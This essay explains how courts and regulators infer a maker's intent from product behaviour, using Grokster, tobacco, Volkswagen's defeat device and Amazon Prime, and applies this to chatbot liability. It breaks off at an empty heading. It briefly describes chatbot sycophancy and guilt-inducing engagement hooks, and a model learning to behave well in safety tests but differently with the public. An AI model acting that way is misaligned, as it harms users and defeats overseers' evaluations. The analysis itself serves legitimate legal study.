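# How regulators infer design intent from product behaviour, applied to conversational AI

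## Intent, negligence and defect: what the law asks about a product's maker

Regulators and courts often have to decide what a company intended, or what it should have known, when their best evidence is the product. Companies seldom write down an improper purpose, and when they do, outsiders may not see the documents for years. Officials and judges therefore infer what they can about the makers from how the product behaves and what happens to the people who use it. They have done this with file-sharing programs, cigarettes, diesel engines, subscription screens and social media feeds.

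Chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech, now raise the same question. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes civil and criminal proceedings over a suicide, a mass shooting and a double murder in which chatbots allegedly played a part. Nobody at the companies wrote the chatbots' replies. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and then adjust it, often by feedback training, which pushes the model towards replies that people, or models trained to imitate their judgments, rate highly. The resulting model can behave in ways its developers did not expect, so their intent is harder to establish than the intent behind a cancel button.

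Sycophancy, one of the three chatbot behaviours that matter most, is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might congratulate a user on her courage when she says she is giving up a prescribed medicine.

An engagement hook is a feature or reply that serves to prolong or increase use. A companion chatbot is one that a company offers as a friend, partner or character for ongoing emotional conversation. It may reproach a user who says goodbye, while an ordinary assistant may end every answer by offering to do one more thing.

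Discouraged abstention is training or scoring that rewards a model more for guessing than for answering "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a model that always guesses will on average score higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

Whether any of these exposes a company to liability depends on which legal rule a plaintiff or regulator invokes. The rules differ a good deal in how much proof they require of what the company knew or intended.

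### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four members of the U.S. Supreme Court in the criminal case Borden v. United States (2021), gave the usual order, from most to least blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence. She took her definitions of the first three from a model criminal code by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* reprints them. A person acts purposefully when she "consciously desires" a result. She acts knowingly when she is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not she wants it. She acts recklessly when she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. A negligent person is unaware of the risk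 but should be aware of it, because a reasonable person in her place would have seen it and taken more care. Civil law adds strict liability below negligence, and it applies whatever the person's state of mind.

Suppose a company sells a bedtime drink, and some people who take it every night find after a month that they cannot sleep without it.

1. Purpose. The company added a habit-forming compound because it wanted customers who could not stop.
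2. Knowledge. It added the compound to make the drink work faster. Its own trial had shown that regular drinkers became dependent, so it knew what would happen and would have preferred otherwise.
3. Recklessness. A company chemist warned that the compound resembled habit-forming sedatives. The managers read the memo and launched without a trial.
4. Negligence. Nobody at the company thought about dependence, though a careful maker would have tested the drink for longer than a week.
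5. Strict liability. The company tested properly and chose a safe recipe. A supplier's contaminated batch put the compound into some bottles anyway, and the company pays for the injuries.

In the first four versions, the bottle on the bedside table is identical and affects the same people in the same way. The differences (a wish, a trial result, a memo, an omission) are all inside the company.

Tort law, the civil law of injuries, treats both purpose and knowledge as intent. The Institute also publishes Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often follow. The Restatement definition, as Cooley Law School quotes it, says a person intends a consequence if she acts to produce it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Read literally, this would make nearly every mass manufacturer an intentional wrongdoer, since any carmaker knows that some of its cars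 will kill someone. The Restatement's drafters therefore advised courts to use the substantial-certainty test only for harm to a particular victim or a small group. As a result, a firm with a million users and a known rate of injury is more likely to face a claim of recklessness, negligence or defect than one of intentional harm.

### Deception and unfairness

Much of American consumer protection law does not require proof of intent or negligence. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has explained what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean in policy statements.

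The FTC (1983) considers a practice deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is whether a reasonable member of that group is likely to be misled. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled or that the seller meant to mislead them. The injury is that consumers make a different choice than they otherwise would have, and a seller's honest mistake can distort that choice as much as a lie does.

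The FTC can make its case without evidence of the seller's state of mind, but such evidence makes the case easier. If a seller intended to convey a particular meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers who take it that way are being reasonable. If the seller intended to make an implied claim, the FTC infers that the claim is material. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew or should have known that buyers needed the missing fact.

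According to the same statement, pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. A notice in small type under a chat window that the model can make mistakes is therefore not an automatic defence. It is less clear whether a reply that a chatbot composes counts as a representation by its maker at all.

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. From 1964 the FTC considered whether a practice injured consumers, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was immoral or unscrupulous. In December 1980 it dropped the third factor, the only one that resembled blame. It told two senators that it had never based a finding on immorality alone and would not do so in future, because such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. Congress put the injury test into the statute in 1994. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade §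 45* (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The bedtime drink would probably fail this test on any rung of the ladder, because the test does not consider the company's motive. Dependence is a health injury, and drinkers could not reasonably avoid a danger that no label mentioned. The company could point to the people who now sleep better, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit against the harm.

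Engagement hooks are harder to fit under the FTC's substantial injury test. The FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional impact as substantial injury, though a footnote left room for extreme cases with clearly demonstrable tangible harm. Another footnote accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Neither footnote clearly covers a chatbot that makes each of ten million users feel guilty for a minute. Several European rules can apply to a design based on its effect as well as its purpose.

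### Where state of mind still counts

Fraud is the clearest example of a claim that depends on the speaker's state of mind. A plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the speaker either knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and that the speaker meant the listener to rely on it. A company that believed its mistaken safety claims may therefore have deceived consumers under Section 5 of the FTC Act without committing fraud.

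Even under Section 5, a company's state of mind matters when the FTC seeks money penalties for breach of a rule. The FTC must show that the company had actual or implied knowledge. The law attributes implied knowledge to a company when objective circumstances made the facts plain.

Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, require more. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice means intent to injure, or despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of others' safety. The bedtime drink's maker could therefore face punitive damages on every rung except the bottom two. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also tie the malice to an officer, director or managing agent. A junior engineer's malice is not enough unless someone at that level authorised or ratified it.

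Executives can be personally liable. In FTC cases, courts will order an individual to stop a deceptive practice if she took part in it or had authority to control it. To make her pay, they generally also require proof that she knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected fraud and avoided finding out. Rinkerman lists company founders and a chief executive among the defendants in the chatbot suits, so what those individuals knew may matter separately from what the company knew.

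### Negligence as arithmetic

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable maker would take against foreseeable harm. The best-known attempt at a formula for how much care is required comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if someone had been aboard to notice the leak, but it sank with its cargo of flour.

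Judge Learned Hand held that the barge owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that it was fair to expect the barge's owner to keep an attendant aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was busy and tugs were constantly moving barges during the short January days. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

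In a hypothetical case, a three-month trial of the bedtime drink would cost $300,000 and would reveal the problem in time to change the recipe. A reasonable maker would put the chance of widespread dependence (P) at 10 per cent and the loss if it happened (L) at $5 million. The expected loss, P × L, is then $500,000, which exceeds the cost of the trial, so the company is negligent if it skips it. If P were 4 per cent, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the company could skip the trial without fault. Each complaint from a customer who cannot sleep without the drink raises a reasonable maker's estimate of P, so an omission that was defensible at launch can become negligent six months later with no change to the product.

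Perry (2024) objects that the usual negligence formula ignores the harm a precaution can do to third parties. In Perry's example, slowing a bus costs $50 by the conventional count and spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm, so failing to slow down is legally unreasonable. But the passengers are medical practitioners travelling to a hospital, and the delay deprives patients of care worth roughly $480. The full cost of slowing down is therefore about $530, more than the harm it prevents, so the legally required choice is the worse one. Chatbot companies could similarly argue that a model declining more questions will protect some people but leave others without help they need. This is a fair point, but a company that makes it should have to support it with an estimate.

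### Defective design and missing warnings

Product liability law focuses on the product rather than its maker. The leading Californian case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. His co-workers shouted to him to jump, and when he did, a piece of falling lumber struck him. His experts faulted the loader for lacking outriggers (stabilising arms), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that he had used the loader on unsuitable terrain, and that seat belts would have made it harder to get out in an emergency. The jury found for the maker by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to consider whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase the court thought too restrictive.

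The court then gave two tests, either of which is enough to establish a design defect, meaning a flaw in a product's plan rather than its manufacture. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its inherent danger. Under both tests, the jury must judge the product, not the maker's conduct.

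The consumer-expectations test lets jurors infer a defect directly from a product's behaviour. According to the notes to California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, ordinary knowledge of a product can support the inference that it did not perform as safely as it should, and in such cases the maker may not respond with expert evidence about risks and benefits. The test works well when a wheel falls off a car, but it is unclear what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot in the fourth hour of a conversation about despair.

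Most states use a risk-utility test that requires the plaintiff to identify a better design. In the Restatement's wording, reproduced in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. Twerski and Henderson (2009), the two law professors who drafted that rule, acknowledge in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that strict liability is largely a label here. They meant the rule to state Hand's negligence formula in plain words, but left out the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They found that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reached a jury only if the plaintiff offered plausible proof of a safer alternative. They were assessing their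 own rule, however, and their survey of the states is now old.

Twerski and Henderson also think that when a court applies the consumer expectations test to products that work exactly as intended, the outcome depends on the jury's whim. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld traces the Restatement's dismissal of that test to a common assumption, shared by the two drafters, that the older rule of strict liability was mainly about manufacturing defects. If that assumption is wrong, the test has a stronger historical basis than they allow. The dispute matters for a chatbot that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery. Such a chatbot has not malfunctioned, and applying the two tests may lead to different conclusions about whether it is defective.

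The alternative has to be a safer version of the same kind of product. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never accepted "category liability", under which a jury could condemn a whole class of products because its risks outweigh its usefulness. An argument that companion chatbots in general do more harm than good will therefore fail under this test. The plaintiff needs to describe a companion chatbot that would have hurt her less at acceptable cost. An earlier release of the same model or a competitor's chatbot is an obvious candidate.

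A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning, if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is close to ordinary negligence, since a "failure" to warn implies a lack of care. A label reading "may be habit-forming after two weeks" might defeat that claim against the bedtime drink, but the design could still be defective if a harmless recipe worked as well. All of this assumes a product, and one of the central disputes in the current suits is whether a chatbot is a product, an information service or a form of expression.

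### Inferring purpose from circumstances

When a claim does require purpose or knowledge, a plaintiff can prove it without a confession by using circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury infers another fact. A wet umbrella, for example, is good evidence of rain. But product behaviour often has several possible causes, and a bad purpose is only one of them.

The likelihood ratio is a way to keep track of this. It measures how much more probable the observed behaviour is if the maker aimed at it than if the maker did not:

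likelihood ratio = P(behaviour, if the maker aimed at it) ÷ P(behaviour, if the maker did not)

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Juries do not do this calculation, but it explains why some facts should persuade them and others should not.

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the drink company wanted its customers dependent, then finds the habit-forming compound in the bottles sent to monthly subscribers but not in those sold in shops. Assume there is a 60 per cent chance that a company aiming at dependence would do this. A company without that aim would do it only through some mix-up between production lines, which has perhaps a 1 per cent chance. The finding is therefore 60 times as likely if the company wanted dependence, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability that it did rises from about 5 per cent to 75 per cent.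 That would satisfy the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, but it would probably fall short of the clear and convincing evidence that California requires for punitive damages.

Now suppose she had found only that customers drink more in their second month than in their first. This is 90 per cent likely if the company aimed at dependence and 75 per cent likely if it did not, because people who enjoy a drink tend to have more of it. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability that the company aimed at dependence from just under 5 per cent to just under 6. Rising consumption is more likely given that aim than the subscriber bottles were (90 per cent against 60), but it is very weak evidence because it is almost as likely without that aim. Ten such facts would still leave the odds at about 1 to 3 if they were independent, and they usually are not. Longer sessions and more frequent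 visits, for instance, may be two measurements of one habit.

Evidence from inside the company can sharply change how likely intent is compared with accident. In *The Rebound Effect*, Nguyen (2024), who was then chief technologist of the FTC but was giving a personal view, argued that investigators who see a dark pattern (a design that tricks, pressures or traps users into choices they would not otherwise make) should examine the business incentives that led to it. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a design. If a company saw in such a test that one version trapped more people, and then shipped that version, accident is no longer a plausible explanation. Nguyen describes an FTC order that requires the sweepstakes company Publishers Clearing House to preserve its records of behavioural research and usability testing.

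The innocent explanation is stronger than usual with chatbots. A developer who doesn't want a flattering model may get one anyway if the people who rate replies during training prefer flattery. Sycophancy is then fairly probable whether or not the developer aimed for it, so a model's flattery is weak evidence of what its maker wanted. The company's actions after it measured the flattery are better evidence, though they bear more on knowledge and recklessness than on purpose.

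## File sharing, cigarettes and diesel engines: purpose read from design

A seller can know what customers do with a product without wanting them to do it. The U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish knowledge from intent in MGM v. Grokster (2005), in which film studios, record companies and songwriters had sued two firms, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away file-sharing software. The software connected users' computers directly to one another, so neither firm held the files or saw which ones people copied.

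The file-sharing firms Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads infringed copyright, and they had known it. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and were exchanging billions of files a month. Yet the firms won in two lower courts, which relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's videocassette recorder. In that case, the Court held that Sony was not at fault merely for selling a machine with substantial lawful uses, even though it knew that some buyers would infringe.

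In Grokster the justices unanimously read the 1984 decision more narrowly. On their reading, it stops courts from presuming a bad purpose from a product's design or distribution alone, unless the product is "good for nothing else" but infringement, but it does not protect a seller whose purpose is clear from other evidence. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows that object through clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement by users. The required state of mind is purpose, the highest level of fault.

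### The evidence in Grokster

In the opinion, Justice David Souter singled out three features of the evidence: the market the firms pursued, their failure to build filters and the way they made money.

The most damaging evidence was the market the companies pursued. Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, was being sued over its users' infringement, and StreamCast wanted those users. One StreamCast executive wrote of being ready to "capture the flood" when Napster closed or began to charge. The company gave away a Napster-compatible program and drafted an advertisement asking where the users went when "the lights went off at Napster". Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to get sued, because a lawsuit would put the company in the news. There was less evidence against Grokster, which had a name apparently derived from Napster, a compatible program called Swaptor, and website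 codes that directed people searching for "Napster" to its site.

Some of this evidence was in the software. StreamCast's program let users search specifically for "Top 40" songs, which were bound to be copyrighted. But most of it came from e-mails and marketing plans. The Court even counted advertisements that StreamCast may never have released, because they showed what the company was trying to do.

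Neither firm had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had also turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. The Court thought these failures underscored the firms' intent, but it cautioned in a footnote that a court cannot find a firm liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if the product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

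That seems right, since a firm may leave out a safeguard because it is expensive or does not work. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a concurring opinion that the studios said filtering was easy, while several apparently disinterested computer science professors agreed with Grokster that it was not. Blocking the monitors is harder to excuse, because it took effort and it is difficult to see what StreamCast gained except less scrutiny.

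The software was free and both firms sold advertising, so their income rose with use, most of which was infringing. The Court said that this alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent, although it fitted the rest of the record. Nearly every business earns more when people use its product more.

The Court called the unlawful objective "unmistakable" but sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding final liability. It also left open how much lawful use a product needs without evidence of a bad purpose. Six justices discussed that question in separate opinions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the firms' proof of lawful use was mostly anecdote, while Breyer and two others thought the existing lawful uses, and those likely to develop, were enough. All six considered the same 90 per cent figure, so even very lopsided effects did not settle the question.

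### Knowledge after Cox v. Sony

Twenty-one years later, the Court gave even less weight to a company's knowledge of infringement. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) describes the dispute between record labels and Cox, an internet provider, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. In 2013 and 2014, the labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement on its subscribers' connections. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld liability for contributory infringement, because Cox knew which accounts were infringing and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

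In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in Grokster, or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some users will infringe is not enough. Cox had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and most people use an internet connection for things other than infringement.

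Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but would have allowed knowledge to establish intent in some cases. They applied tort law's substantial-certainty test but thought Cox did not know enough to meet it. A notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a patient in a hospital.

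Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could act on what it learned about them. The objection is good, and it applies more strongly to a chatbot company, which runs the model itself and can change it after any complaint.

Cox is also a narrower precedent than its language suggests. It concerns a company's liability when its customers infringe other people's copyright. Someone who says a chatbot harmed her directly can sue for negligence or defective design, and neither claim requires purpose. Even in trademark law, which is closely related to copyright, the Supreme Court has since 1982 held a supplier liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge that standard now.

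### Nicotine and the meaning of "intended"

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to prove intent for another reason, to show that it had any authority over cigarettes. Under federal law, a product other than food is a drug or device if its maker intended it "to affect the structure or any function of the body." Cigarette makers did not advertise their product as a drug, but in August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco anyway. The FDA's *Executive Summary Regarding Jurisdictional Determination* gives three grounds for finding intent, each of which the agency considered sufficient on its own.

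The agency argued partly from foreseeability. It cited an old legal presumption that people intend the consequences of their acts, and its own regulation, which let it infer intended use if a maker knew, or should have known from the facts it had, that people widely used the product as a drug. By 1996 every major health organisation with expertise in addiction recognised nicotine as addictive, so any reasonable maker would have foreseen that smokers would become dependent. This test for intent is close to a test for negligence, because even a maker that had never thought about nicotine would count as intending addiction.

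A regulator can also come to infer intent when the product hasn't changed. In the late 1970s, the FDA rejected a petition to regulate cigarettes because it lacked evidence. Between 1980 and 1994, one medical body after another concluded that nicotine was addictive, and the FDA treated their agreement as part of the new evidence of what manufacturers intended. The agency retreated a little in 2021, when it amended the regulation so that a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use does not alone establish that the company intends that use.

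The FDA also inferred intent from how consumers used cigarettes. Studies put the share of smokers addicted to nicotine at 77 to 92 per cent, and the agency read a 1980 appeals decision as allowing it to infer intent from such use even without other evidence. This is weak proof of what anyone at a tobacco company actually wanted, because tobacco naturally contains nicotine, so a company that just rolled dried leaves in paper would also have had addicted customers.

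The argument from design was better because it concerned what the makers had done to the nicotine. They had spent decades lowering the tar in cigarettes while keeping the nicotine up. They blended nicotine-rich tobacco into low-tar brands and used filters and ventilation that removed proportionally more tar than nicotine. They added ammonia compounds that made the smoke more alkaline, which releases more of the nicotine in its "free" form. Brown & Williamson used genetic engineering to breed a high-nicotine tobacco plant. In its full determination, *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), the FDA argued under a separate heading that the richer blends were not due "to Accident or Taste", evidently because it saw that these were the innocent explanations it had to rule out.

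Moist snuff, a smokeless tobacco, is an even clearer example. Snuff sold to beginners was more acidic and delivered little free nicotine, so new users could build up tolerance without nausea or vomiting. Brands for experienced users were more alkaline and delivered much more free nicotine. A vice-president of the largest maker called one low-nicotine brand "the introductory product" and described a "normal graduation process". The range of strengths already suggested a progression, and his remarks left little doubt that the company had planned it.

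The cigarette makers replied that they designed cigarettes to meet adult smokers' preferences. The FDA answered that most smokers prefer enough nicotine to sustain their addiction, so a company that satisfies that preference is supplying a drug effect. The same answer applies to a chatbot developer who says that users prefer flattery, at least if the product partly created that preference.

The cigarette makers' main legal argument was that a product's intended use depends only on what its seller claims for it. The FDA replied that a company could then sell a powerful tranquilliser for its "pleasurable" effect and escape regulation altogether.

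The U.S. Supreme Court never chose between these positions. In FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000), it assumed for the sake of argument that a maker could intend a drug effect without claiming one, but still struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the statute requires drugs and devices to be safe for their intended use, and the FDA itself had found that cigarettes were dangerous and killed more than 400,000 people a year. If cigarettes were devices, the agency would have had to ban them, which Congress clearly did not want. Since 1965 Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health, while the FDA repeatedly told it that the agency had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. Congress granted that authority in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. Anyone who cites the FDA's theory of intent against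 a chatbot company should therefore disclose that the Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected it.

### What the tobacco companies' files proved

The federal government had more success with a fraud case. In 1999 it sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under a civil racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler heard nine months of evidence, including almost 14,000 exhibits, and ruled against most of the companies in August 2006. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

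Fraud depends on what the speaker knew, and the companies' own files showed what they knew. They had studied how a cigarette's physical and chemical design changes the nicotine a smoker receives, acknowledged internally that nicotine was addictive, and engineered their products to create and sustain that addiction. In public they denied all of this for decades. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes Kessler as writing that they "manipulated the use of nicotine so as to increase and perpetuate addiction". CNNMoney (2006) quotes her as saying that their goal was "to make money with little, if any, regard for individual suffering".

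Kessler found fraud in the companies' public denials. She did not hold that designing an addictive cigarette was itself illegal. The design findings mattered because they showed that the denials were false, and because the people making them had reason to know it.

Low-tar cigarettes show how much the companies' internal files added to the evidence. Smokers who switched to them took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar than the advertised figures suggested. An outsider who noticed the gap could have blamed the smokers. Only the internal files could establish that the companies had researched this behaviour and, for some time, understood it better than regulators did, while they went on selling the brands to people worried about their health.

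Even with the files, Kessler concluded that the government had failed to show that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell feasible, less hazardous designs. A court may therefore be convinced that a company designed a product for dependence, but not that it deliberately passed over a safer one. Lawyers bringing a design-defect claim have less to prove here, since they need only show that a reasonable alternative existed.

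### Volkswagen's switch

In the Volkswagen diesel case, the product itself provided far more evidence. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well.

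The excess emissions could still have been accidental at that point. Volkswagen told regulators that they came from technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed what regulators call a defeat device.

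In its notice of violation that month, the EPA described how the device worked. Software in the engine's computer monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test pattern, the computer ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise, it switched to a "road calibration" that weakened them, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal level.

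It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for this. A car on laboratory rollers can "drive" for twenty minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel, which almost never happens on a road. The steering angle doesn't help an engineer make diesel burn cleanly, but it is an excellent way to recognise a laboratory. A faulty sensor or a worn part would make emissions vary with temperature, load or age, not with the test schedule.

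A less precise trigger leaves more room for argument. Volkswagen's replacement software in Europe ran one of the emission controls at full strength only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and engineers can argue that cold air threatens the engine. In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this was also a defeat device, with only a narrow exception for preventing sudden damage that would endanger people in the car. The judges based the ruling on the software's effect in normal driving and did not have to find that anyone meant to cheat.

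American civil law did not require proof of purpose either. The Clean Air Act prohibits a component if a principal effect of it is to defeat emission controls and the seller knows or should know that it is for that use. Regulators needed the company's documents mainly for the criminal case. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. In the agreed statement of facts, it admitted that supervisors had turned to the software after realising, around 2006, that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell. When parts later began to fail, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, and added the steering-wheel check to make the detection more accurate. Investigators could not have learned any of this,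 or who had deleted files once the inquiry began, by examining the car.

### How much the product proved

The three cases differ mainly in how well an innocent explanation fits the behaviour, which the likelihood ratio measures. In Volkswagen's case, it hardly fits. The software had lawful functions, but the part that recognised the test was, in the language of the copyright cases, good for nothing else. The behaviour alone was enough to infer that somebody had designed the car to pass the test and pollute on the road. Investigators needed documents to establish who was responsible and what they had known.

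Widespread addiction to cigarettes is weak evidence that their makers intended it, because it is about as likely if they were indifferent. Nicotine that stays high while tar falls is stronger evidence of purpose, and selling snuff in two strengths for two kinds of customer is stronger still. Even then, a maker could say that it was pursuing taste or satisfaction, and it took decades of internal research to make that reply implausible. Lawyers suing social media companies later borrowed the comparison with tobacco, and they needed internal research as well.

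Of the three products, Grokster's software was the weakest evidence of intent. A program that shares any file its users choose will carry mostly popular music, whether or not its makers want that. The studios therefore had to rely on marketing, e-mails and the pursuit of Napster's customers. The business model strengthened their case but could not have established intent on its own.

The Volkswagen inference also depends on the fact that an engineer had to write the instruction to check the steering wheel. A chatbot that behaves well in a safety test and badly with the public would look similar from outside, but a model can learn to behave differently in the two settings without anyone asking for it. An investigator who found such a difference would still have to examine the training records and what the company did after its own tests revealed the gap.

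## Amazon Prime: sign-up and cancellation screens as evidence

Unlike Volkswagen's steering-wheel check, a large orange button can have plenty of lawful reasons behind it. The FTC therefore needed to show more than eye-catching screens when it sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, the retailer's subscription for faster delivery and streaming. Much of the argument in the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) concerns what Amazon learned from running those screens and what it did next.

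The main statute was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which covers online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A seller can break any of these rules unintentionally.

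### Joining

Until late 2022, a shopper buying something on Amazon's website typically went through several pages. She first chose a delivery speed. The fastest free option came with a free trial of Prime, and in some versions Amazon had already selected it. She then chose a payment card on a page that did not mention Prime.

She then reached a page she could not skip, which Amazon called the Universal Prime Decision Page. In a 2018 version, a large orange button near the bottom right was labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, which became a paid subscription if she did nothing. To refuse, she had to click a plain blue link labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and renewal terms were in small print at the bottom, and on a phone she might have to scroll to see them.

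Amazon enrolled a shopper who clicked the orange button even if she then abandoned her purchase. If she declined, Amazon offered Prime again on the last page, with the words "No commitments". A shopper who accepted that offer by mistake could remove it only by finding a small control in her order and deleting the subscription like any other item.

Amazon's experts replied that shoppers have seen many pages with a coloured button for yes and a plain link for no, and understand them. That is plausible for most shoppers, but Amazon is so large that a page that confuses only a few per cent of them will enrol many people by accident.

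### Leaving

Amazon called its cancellation process Iliad. The FTC made a good deal of the name, since Homer's poem is about a long war, but a codename is weak evidence. Somebody may have thought it was funny. The process itself is better evidence. On a computer, a member who started from Amazon's home page had to do the following:

1. Open the account menu and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column.
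2. Click "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership", which opened the cancellation process but did not end the membership.
3. Look at a summary of the benefits she had used, with links to deals, films and music that would take her out of the process, and click "Continue to Cancel".
4. Look at cheaper ways to pay for Prime, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
5. Choose among five options on a final page. She could ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date or, at the very bottom, end it now.

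The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process for cancelling Prime, compared with one or two clicks to join. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight pages. Amazon launched the cancellation process in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until the spring of 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) describes how the first page of Amazon's cancellation process once had a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits" that did not cancel anything. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabelled it "Continue to Cancel" so that customers would not expect it to cancel at once. American customers did not get the new label until October 2022, more than a year after Amazon had found reason to correct the old one elsewhere.

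A company may try to persuade departing customers to stay, so the FTC needed evidence that Iliad was obstructing people rather than just persuading them. It found that many members who entered the process and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, and that those who failed had not clicked a button to keep their membership. Members whom Amazon had persuaded to stay would probably have ordered something or watched a film in that time, so the lack of use suggests that these members had given up or thought they had already cancelled.

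### What the judge decided before trial

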